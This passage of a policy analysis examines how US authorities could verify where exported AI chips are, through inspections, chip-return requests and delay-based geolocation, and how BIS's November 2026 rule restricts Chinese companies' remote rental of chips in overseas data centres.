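In the Super Micro case, the alleged conspirators showed non-working replicas to two sets of inspectors, so counting boxes and reading stickers was not enough. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors test whether the equipment works, check the labels for tampering and confirm the identity of the people showing them round. Inspectors could also pick a few servers and have their chips sign a random number, which a replica could not do. They could check electricity bills too, since servers that don't work use no power.

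The high rating for inspections seems fair only with those additions. An inspector without a list of serial numbers may still notice that a building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds, but a well-staged room could fool someone who only looks at it.

Inspections also take a lot of labour, and BIS has few people to do them. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where a less labour-intensive check has found a problem. Accredited private auditors could do some of the inspections.

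### Inspection by video

The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings, so it doesn't need an inspector there all the time. In Iraq, UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines.

Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in a data centre in view of another, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on the other. Each camera would also have a digital certificate showing which device the pictures came from. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, they suggest a walkthrough in which an employee carries a camera and an auditor tells them what to do, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

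The unpredictable instructions are meant to defeat recordings and AI-generated video. As AI gets better at producing video in real time, the medium rating for both methods may prove too high. Video also can't distinguish a good replica from a real server, so the auditor would still need the chips to identify themselves.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspection system concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, even a perfect inspection of a declared data centre in Johor would reveal nothing about chips that a front company bought in Houston and never declared.

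### Asking for a chip back

BIS could pick serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send in those chips, instead of visiting. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours, with delivery by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that the chips were genuine and send them back. BIS could lend the owner spare chips in the meantime.

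The deadline is meant to leave a smuggler too little time to bring a chip back from China. It could still be done, since the flight takes only a few hours, but the smuggler would have to remove the chip from a working data centre, get it past customs, and then hand it to a courier in the right country.

The more chips BIS asks for in a request, the more likely it is to discover that some are missing. Suppose a company has bought 2,000 chips and secretly sent 200 of them to China. If BIS asks for two at random, it has a 19 per cent chance of naming at least one that is missing. If it asks for 20, the chance is about 88 per cent.

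Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would be a small burden because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. A request for two more would add little, but a request for 20 would more than triple the number removed from its servers that year. Small requests therefore work well against a front company that has sent all its chips to China, since any chip BIS names will be missing, but poorly against a real data centre that sells a few on the side.

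The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Measuring distance by delay

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be.

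1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, to be sure the right chip replied, and stops the clock.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so at 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away. In general, the maximum distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds.

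The true distance is nearly always shorter than the maximum calculated from the reply time, because cables don't run straight and the chip and network equipment take time to process the message. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds could come from the building next door over a slow connection, but not through fibre from 3,000 kilometres away.

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out China as the chip's location. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal through ordinary fibre would need almost 20 milliseconds to get there and back. Radio signals are faster, at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, but the farthest they could go and return in 10 milliseconds is 1,500 kilometres, still well short of Hainan.

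A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 60 milliseconds to answer the server in Singapore might be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, or in Malaysia on a congested network. The rule should therefore make the owner prove that a chip is close to an approved place, instead of making BIS prove that it is in China. An owner who added delay would then only make the chip fail the test.

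Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. When a border is near, the servers need to be close to the chips. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a server on that part of the Taiwanese coast would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to rule out the Chinese mainland.

Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary working prototype for the H100, which shows that the method can run on chips already in use. This matters because replacing them all would take years. The prototype does not show how the method would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

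A private high-speed line can make a chip look closer to a timing server than it is if the checker assumes typical internet speeds. Using the strict physical limit on signal speed avoids this but gives a less precise location. Someone who took over one of the timing servers or copied a chip's secret key could fake the result altogether, so the high rating depends on keeping the servers and keys secure.

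### What a reply leaves out

A fast reply doesn't show who is using the chip. A server in Johor would give the same reply whether its user was a Malaysian bank or a company in Beijing renting it over the internet. The reply also doesn't show who owns the chip unless somebody keeps the register up to date.

The method also works only once a chip is running and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. Smugglers who send servers straight to China can evade it by never connecting the servers to the checking system.

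If a chip doesn't respond, the authorities have to decide how to interpret that. The chip may have been smuggled into China, but it may also be broken, in storage, or on a network that its owner has isolated for security. The authorities should ask the declared owner for an explanation and inspect the site if the explanation isn't convincing. An established cloud firm will usually have an explanation, and it stands to lose a good deal if it doesn't.

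If the buyer was a front company, BIS may find no one left to question. It would then know roughly when the chips went missing but not where they were, and would have little chance of recovering them, though it could still stop the next order. Sellers could limit the loss to one instalment by splitting large orders and sending each instalment only after the chips in the previous one had checked in.

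### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its own software for locating chips, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and at first made it optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

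Fleet Intelligence, by far the largest trial of location checking, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. But the Commerce Department approved nearly nine times as many chips for Chinese companies alone in about half a year. Customers who volunteered for tracking are also presumably among the least likely to be smuggling, so the trial may provide little evidence so far of how well the software catches smugglers.

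Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the water in Malaysia, even though moving a chip between them can now require a licence.

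The larger gap is that some buyers would not have to use the software. The requirement would not cover the Houston buyer, who was in the United States and was not a cloud firm. It also may not cover RiCloud, the Chinese-owned company in San Jose. Nvidia could close much of this gap by making the software a condition of sale for every large order, wherever the buyer is.

Nvidia has the leverage to require monitoring from some buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. An honest provider has good reason to join, since partners can get better access to chips. But a front company that buys from a reseller and disappears after one shipment has no use for partner status.

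### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of tracking. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. As of 5 December 2026, it is not law.

The bill's chances have improved greatly since the Megaspeed scandal. In mid-November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

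The other two bills are about which goods China can buy. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and this year's contains spending that President Trump wants. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 per cent. Given Scott's agreement, that looks a little low for the Chip Security Act. But negotiators can still change the text, and last year Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed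 from the defence bill.

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would choose how companies comply, and it might not require a tracker on every chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips among the options. If the department accepted company statements, they might be little better than the end-use certificates that smugglers already falsify.

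In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, criticises the version that the House committee passed because it calls for "periodic" audits but does not say that they must be random or at short notice. This is a good point, given what allegedly happened to the inspectors in the Super Micro case, though the Commerce Department could fix this gap in its own rules. Rehman also objects that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. That is a long time in this market, but the department could act sooner.

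The committee's text has a more serious gap for straw purchases. It covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but not chips sold inside the United States. An exporter sending servers openly to Malaysia would have to fit a security mechanism, while the reseller in the Texas example would not. Even if Nvidia put the same firmware, the software built into the chip, on everything it makes, the Act would not require an American buyer to let anyone use that firmware.

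### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. Nvidia's later announcement about Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

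Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe adding geolocation to chips as a well-defined technical task and enforcing export controls as a much messier one. Enforcement based on geolocation is still untested, since nobody has yet shown that a government can follow up thousands of missed replies to location checks and distinguish smuggling from technical faults such as bad cables.

Security is a more serious objection. Some had suggested that exported chips should have a switch for disabling them remotely. Nvidia responded in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

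A location check can work without a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, which gives the server no power to stop the chip or read its data. Avellar and Grunewald would also limit how much the location software can interact with the rest of the chip. Any added software may contain bugs that hackers can exploit, so independent researchers should test the location software before BIS requires it.

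The fear that location checks would lead to kill switches is still reasonable. Once officials can see that 500 chips have stopped responding, some will ask why they can't switch those chips off. A kill switch would be much more effective against smugglers than a location check, but a mistake or an attack could then shut down the computers of a law-abiding hospital or bank. If Congress wants location checks without that risk, it could say in the Act that the checks may not disable a chip.

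Foreign customers may also dislike having an American company or agency know where their chips are. Delay measurement reveals fairly little, since it can confirm that a chip is near Singapore without identifying the building. Customers with isolated networks could accept inspections instead. Some buyers may turn to non-American chips anyway, although tracking deters buyers less than a licence requirement does.

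Cost is the weakest objection to delay measurement. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the network of servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure is close to the price of the single order of twenty servers in the Texas example. Fleet Intelligence is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The main expense would be follow-up, because someone has to ask why whenever chips go silent without explanation, and some cases require a visit.

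### Resale notices and the time to a failed check

A register with regular checks would allow chip versions of two tools from gun tracing, the multiple-sale report and time-to-crime.

An order for 160 chips is ordinary business, unlike the purchase of two pistols in a week, so a large chip order alone is weak evidence of smuggling. Adding up orders across sellers would be more useful. If sellers reported chip orders to BIS by serial number, BIS could see when a firm had bought twenty servers by ordering five from each of four resellers. A smuggler could respond by using four front companies, although they might share a director, an address or a source of money.

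Buyers should also have to file a notice when they resell chips, giving the serial numbers, the new owner and the new site. Gun buyers can explain a missing gun by saying they sold it to a stranger. Under this rule, a company that said the same about missing chips would be admitting that it had failed to report the sale. The rule would have to cover sales inside the United States to apply to the Houston buyer. Honest resellers would have more paperwork, but they already know what they sold and to whom.

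The counterpart to time-to-crime would be the interval between delivery and the first failed check. Suppose a server arrives in March, passes monthly checks through June and fails in July. It probably moved, broke or went offline between the June and July checks. If BIS inspected only once a year, the server could have left at any time since the last visit. The record therefore has to show both the last check the server passed and the first it failed.

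A server that never passes a check suggests that the buyer never meant to install it, much as a pistol that police recover a week after its sale suggests a straw purchase. A server that disappears after two years more likely belonged to an honest company that sold its old equipment or went bankrupt.

These intervals would be most useful for comparing sellers. Suppose two resellers each sell 4,000 chips. Within 90 days, 120 of the first reseller's chips fail without explanation, compared with eight of the second's. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, ordinary faults would account for four or five failures per reseller. The second reseller's total is unremarkable, but the first reseller would need to explain why its total is so much higher.

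In one respect, the chip figures would be better evidence than time-to-crime. They would cover every chip on the register, including those nobody ever finds, whereas time-to-crime covers only the guns that police recover and trace. The figures still would not show that the first reseller knew anything, because one large customer could account for all 120 failures and might have deceived the reseller as well.

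## Renting restricted chips through cloud resellers

Location checks can't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes this gap. BIS closed much of it on 19 November 2026 by adding 15 C.F.R. § 744.24 to the EAR.

The gun offences fit chip rental badly because section 932 requires a purchase and section 933 requires a handover, and a cloud customer never takes possession of anything. The nearest equivalent is a shooting range that rents out pistols. A customer who fires one there and returns it doesn't fill in Form 4473, because the gun never leaves the premises. A felon who does this still commits a crime, because he possesses the pistol while holding it. A company in Beijing never holds the server it uses in Malaysia, so even a ban on possession would not cover it. A rule on renting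 chips would have to limit use instead, and its drafters would have to decide how much to allow.

### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the customer any controlled goods, software or technology. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Under similar opinions on software, a foreigner could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the foreigner couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

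From November 2023, a seller needed a licence from BIS to supply a single H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian data centre could apparently rent the same subsidiary ten thousand of them without one. In May 2025, BIS warned that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a cloud firm would use the chips to train models for a D:5 company's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover training ordinary commercial models.

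BIS's worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 also included a red flag for cloud firms that helped train certain advanced models for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The red flag depended on a new control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS never enforced the scheme, and the November rule removed that control.

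BIS's January 2026 policy on licensed sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Chinese buyer of H200s to screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the exporter's certification about prohibited users covers remote users as well as direct recipients. For much of 2026, a data centre in Shanghai with licensed H200s therefore faced stricter rules about its cloud customers than a data centre in Johor with newer chips.

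### Two American proposals

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identities of foreign customers. The American firms would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal resembled a gun shop's identity check without the background check, because most foreign customers could still have rented whatever they wanted.

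The department does not seem to have issued a final version. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, although the order behind the identity checks dates from his first term.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by giving BIS explicit power to require licences for remote use of controlled items, wherever the items are. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but the bill has not become law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it as pending legislation on 4 December.

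### How § 744.24 works

BIS's November rule attaches the restriction to the chips and leaves the 2009 opinion partly standing, so AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) is not quite right to summarise it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will give certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.

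BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial if a seller wants to supply the same chips to the same company outside China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore has a better chance of renting B300s lawfully than of buying them. The difference makes some sense, since a cloud firm can cut off a customer but a seller can't take back a chip.

Suppose a data centre opens with only Japanese customers and takes on a large Chinese one two years later. Although no chip moves, BIS can treat the new customer's arrival as a transfer, because the EAR define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end user or end use. BIS says the data centre's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

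The method seems to leave out data centres in the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas has never been exported, and the rules on transfers within a country cover only foreign countries. A Chinese AI company could apparently still rent thousands of chips there without anyone needing a licence. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the cloud firm to find out who the customer was, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict the rental.

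Section 744.24 uses the EAR's usual definition of knowledge, but here knowledge determines whether the exporter needs a licence at all. An exporter that honestly did not know about a Chinese tenant needed no licence under that section, so BIS can't fine it, although it can fine exporters for most unlicensed exports made by mistake.

That would reward exporters for not asking, so BIS states that data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This is stricter than BIS's general advice, which lets a seller who sees no red flags rely on what the customer says. It also covers more than the licence test. A Chinese investor's 20 per cent stake in a Japanese company would not make the company Chinese under the headquarters test, but the cloud firm should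 still find out about it.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. But chips used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company in Beijing, does both kinds of work. A cloud firm relying on this exception would need a way to check that the customer was still running a recommender system.

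**Existing customers.** A data centre that was already providing a significant amount of computing power to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because the chips are already abroad, and continuing to serve an existing customer is hard to describe as a new transfer. The threat is serious for a cloud firm that needs the next generation of chips, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

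BIS had been similarly cautious in May about chips that data centres had received without the required licence. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* reports that, until further notice, the data centres did not have to stop using them.

### What the limit allows

A "significant" volume means chips whose TPP ratings add up to more than 12,000,000. The H100 and H200 are each rated at 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 of either chip. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports that rating, since it equates a quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each.

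For the B300, Nvidia's figures for an eight-chip server imply about 13,500 trillion four-bit operations a second per chip, which gives a TPP of roughly 54,000. (A chip's rating is the highest it reaches at any bit length.)

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | about 222 | 27 |

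The twenty B300 servers in the Texas example total 8.6 million TPP. A Chinese company that paid someone to smuggle them to Shenzhen would be taking part in a serious crime, but it could apparently rent the same servers in Osaka without anyone needing a licence.

That is enough computing power to be useful. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 758 H100s could do the same training in about five months. Training the largest current models would take them far longer.

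The limit also applies to capacity, regardless of how long a company rents it. A company that rents 220 B300s for a year stays below the limit and gets 2,640 chip-months of work. Renting 1,000 of them for one month goes well above the limit, even though it provides less than half as much work. BIS presumably chose capacity because it is easy to count, and because training a frontier model in a reasonable time takes many chips at once.

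BIS is less clear about whose use counts. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies", so the limit might apply to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes it as a limit on access at a single data centre, or across linked ones, which fits the second reading better. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 100 B300s at one data centre, their total would be far above a combined limit even though none of them exceeded an individual one. BIS should specify which reading applies before the February deadline.

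### A data centre, a reseller and a hidden parent

Suppose a data centre in Osaka buys 1,000 B300s from an American server maker and leases them to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller sublets 400 to a firm in Tokyo whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Those 400 chips total 21.6 million TPP, nearly twice the limit, so someone may need a licence.

| Party | What it can easily learn | When it is responsible |
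|---|---|---|
| Server maker | The data centre's plans and perhaps its main customer | If it knows when it ships the chips that a D:5 company will have access above the limit, even through a reseller |
| Data centre | The reseller's identity and payments | If it knows about the Tokyo firm's parent, whether from the start or when the sublease begins |
| Reseller | The Tokyo firm's identity, payments and declared owners | Possibly as a party making the transfer, or for causing or aiding someone else's violation |
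| Tokyo firm | Its own parent and plans | Probably for causing a violation, if it knowingly hid its parent to avoid the licence requirement |

Because of the word "indirect", the data centre cannot treat the Singapore reseller as its only customer. If an email from the reseller mentions a large client in Shenzhen, the data centre may be aware of a high probability that a Chinese company will use the chips, and it must find out more. BIS often exempts products that combine foreign parts with small amounts of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption is unavailable when someone in the chain knows of a prohibited use.

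If the reseller finds the Tokyo firm a year after the chips arrive, and nobody planned this beforehand, the server maker is not responsible. Responsibility falls on whoever makes or permits the change of use while knowing about the parent in Shenzhen.

The companies with the clearest duty to get a licence are therefore the ones that know least about the final user. The Tokyo firm knows who that user is, but it neither owns the chips nor applies for the licence. Long chains of buyers cause the same difficulty in gun law, although someone ends up with the gun itself, and police may find it.

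Data centres could reduce the problem through their contracts. The Osaka operator could require the reseller to name every customer with more than, say, 50 chips, along with that customer's ultimate parent, and to impose the same terms on anyone who sublets again. If the reseller objects that its customer list is a trade secret, it could give the names to an independent auditor instead. Refusing to do even that would be a red flag.

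### Splitting a rental

A Chinese company that wants 600 B300s, or 32.4 million TPP, could open three accounts in the names of different subsidiaries and rent 200 chips through each. Each account would have 10.8 million TPP, which is below the limit. If all three accounts were at the same data centre and the operator knew the subsidiaries had the same parent, splitting the order should not get around the limit, because the parent would have access to all 600 chips.

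The company could instead rent through three straw tenants that have local owners on paper. The operator would then see three customers from Singapore or Japan, none of which would count towards the limit. These tenants would act much like a straw purchaser at a gun shop.

A simpler approach would be to rent 200 chips at each of three unconnected data centres. This may be legal. The rule combines "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites belonging to competing operators would not normally count as linked. They could if the customer connected them through its own network, but the operators might not know about the connection.

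Multiple-sale reports for guns have the same weakness, since a buyer can avoid them by going to several shops. But the gun threshold only triggers a report, and avoiding it does not make an unlawful purchase lawful. Staying below the threshold in § 744.24 removes the need for a licence, so a Chinese company has an obvious reason to split its rentals, and doing so may be entirely lawful.

Splitting the training of a model across sites slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance delays this. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can keep its own copy and answer different users. AIAIAI.FYI reports a prediction by SemiAnalysis that Chinese AI companies may train their models at home and run them overseas. If so, they will be sending abroad the work that is easiest to keep below the limit.

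BIS could respond by asking data centres to report smaller rentals, perhaps those above 3 million TPP (about 55 B300s). It could then add up the rentals of companies with the same parent across different operators. The reports would have to cover all large tenants, whatever their declared nationality, or they would miss straw tenants. Foreign companies would then be giving an American agency a considerable amount of confidential business information.

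### What a cloud firm can see

A cloud firm has a big advantage over a gun dealer or a chip reseller because it deals with its customer for as long as the rental lasts. It receives a payment every month, can repeat its questions when something changes, and can end the service if the answers are bad. A gun dealer usually has a few minutes with the buyer and no control over the gun afterwards.

Payments are probably the easiest evidence to use. If the Tokyo firm has eight employees and no revenue but pays several million dollars a month on time, somebody else is supplying the money. The cloud firm could ask for financial accounts or a funding agreement. However, the customer can disguise the source of the money, just as a chip buyer can.

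Ownership is harder to establish. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), which discusses the suspended 50 per cent rule, warns that no commercial screening tool adds up ownership by companies on different restricted lists. It adds that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. The screening problem should be smaller under § 744.24, which depends on finding one ultimate parent and not on adding up shares. But the legal conflict could be just as serious, since the cloud firm may need information that the customer can't lawfully provide.

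The cloud firm can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data goes in and out. Training usually keeps all the chips busy for days or weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside. A service that answers users tends to be busiest at certain hours and sends out a steady stream of data. These patterns could reveal that a customer who claimed to be running a recommender system was doing something else, although training a recommender can look much like training a language model.

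Usage patterns don't show who the customer is. Someone in Shenzhen can log in through a server in Tokyo, and a Chinese engineer at an honest Japanese company may log in from Shanghai while visiting her parents. The cloud firm may also not be able to see what is running, because large customers often rent entire servers, install their own software, and have good commercial reasons to keep the firm from reading their data. Usage patterns are therefore best for deciding which customers to question, and ownership and payment records are best for judging the answers.

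### Auditing the rented capacity

An auditor can learn a lot by comparing the number of chips in the building with the number in the contracts, without looking at anyone's data. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 B300s. Its operator rents 1,100 to Japanese companies, 500 to a reseller and 200 to a Chinese games company, and says the other 200 are idle.

The auditor would first check the chips reported as idle. If the electricity records show them running at full power every night, somebody is using them. The operator might be running its own software or serving a customer it left off the list.

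The games company's 200 chips come to 10.8 million TPP, so on the combined reading of the limit there is room for only 22 more before the data centre needs a licence. If the reseller has sublet even 23 of its 500 chips to another Chinese company, the data centre is over the limit. The operator can't tell whether it needs a licence without the reseller's customer list, so the auditor has to be able to inspect the reseller's contracts as well.

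Such an audit should be good at catching operators who hide Chinese customers, and resellers who do so if it extends to them. A straw tenant with its own staff and a convincing owner would probably pass. But a rental generates monthly payments and usage records, so the auditor has more to compare with the paperwork than with a single sale.

BIS could require these audits as a condition of any licence under § 744.24. It could also collect figures on rented capacity through reports it already requires. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption for American companies in the five newly restricted countries depends on monthly reports. Adding a line for large tenants to those reports would be a small change and would show whether an exempt American-owned data centre in Johor was mainly serving Chinese customers.

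### Megaspeed and the Malaysian data centres

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, rents out computing power from its data centres, which makes it a useful case for distinguishing renting from smuggling. News reports describe two suspicions about it. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports a suspicion that it diverted the chips themselves to China in violation of export controls.

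If the chips stayed in Megaspeed's data centres and Chinese customers logged in remotely, the rentals alone would probably not have broken US export law before November 2026. Megaspeed or its suppliers could still have broken it in other ways, for example by concealing a Chinese parent company when buying the chips. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal whatever they were used for, but no court has found that Megaspeed did this.

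A cloud firm would be a good front for physical smuggling because it has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of chips. Its customers never see the chips, so they might not notice if 500 disappeared.

Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres goes well beyond Megaspeed. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen for good reasons.

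He seems largely right about the law, because BIS had told companies since 2009 that its rules did not cover remote computing. But "chosen" is a little generous. BIS wrote that opinion long before anyone restricted AI chips, and the government was slow to revisit it after restricting them.

BIS now seems less willing to accept that past rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users. A company accused over such a project would have a strong defence if it had only rented out computing power in reliance on BIS's published opinions. The defence would be weaker if the data centre had in effect bought the chips for one Chinese company, which paid for them and had exclusive use of them for their whole working life, because that arrangement looks much more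 like a straw purchase than an ordinary cloud service does.

### Responses to the rule

BIS (2026) defended the rule on the grounds that it treats remote access more like physical shipments, which are already controlled. This is a good argument if the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI companies, since a B300 in Johor can help them train a model about as well as one in Shenzhen. Supporters of the old position could answer that a rented chip earns money for a non-Chinese company and remains under that company's control.

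Some complained about how the rule was made. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, as Stan reports. The authorship does not make the rule wrong, but BIS will have to interpret and enforce a complicated text it did not write. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that issuing the rule could help the Commerce Department push back against its critics.

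Industry has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power they provide to Chinese customers separate. That would make compliance easier, but it could help an operator keep each site below the threshold.

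AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The government presumably wanted some of this, since the rule is meant to stop large rentals to Chinese companies. The figure would better measure harm to honest business if it separated those rentals from other customers' projects, and cancellations from delays.

Governments in the region have been cautious or hostile. Singapore's ministries said they had discussed with US authorities how to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The request is reasonable, since a Singaporean bank with no Chinese owner or customers now has to wait for a licence because of what other companies may have done. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce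 Ministry threatened countermeasures.

Chip sellers have gone further than BIS asked. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers have told cloud firms they will not supply any that rent capacity to Chinese companies. The BIS rule allows small rentals, recommender systems and anything BIS licenses. A seller may reasonably prefer a simple ban to estimating a customer's aggregate TPP, particularly when the seller's liability depends on what it knows.

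A blanket ban is easier to enforce than the rule, because one known Chinese tenant is enough to establish a violation. But the ban also gives Chinese companies that could have rented lawfully a reason to hide who they are. A games company that wants fifty chips may rent them under a Singaporean friend's name, and the cloud firm will have more false identities to sort through when it looks for the customers BIS is worried about.

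## How much chip smuggling is caught and whether penalties deter it

Nobody knows how many restricted AI chips reach China, or what share of the smuggling the authorities discover. The best estimates are in the hundreds of thousands of chips for 2024 and 2025. American prosecutors have brought charges over between 3 per cent and nearly half of those chips, depending on the figures used.

### Estimates of the total

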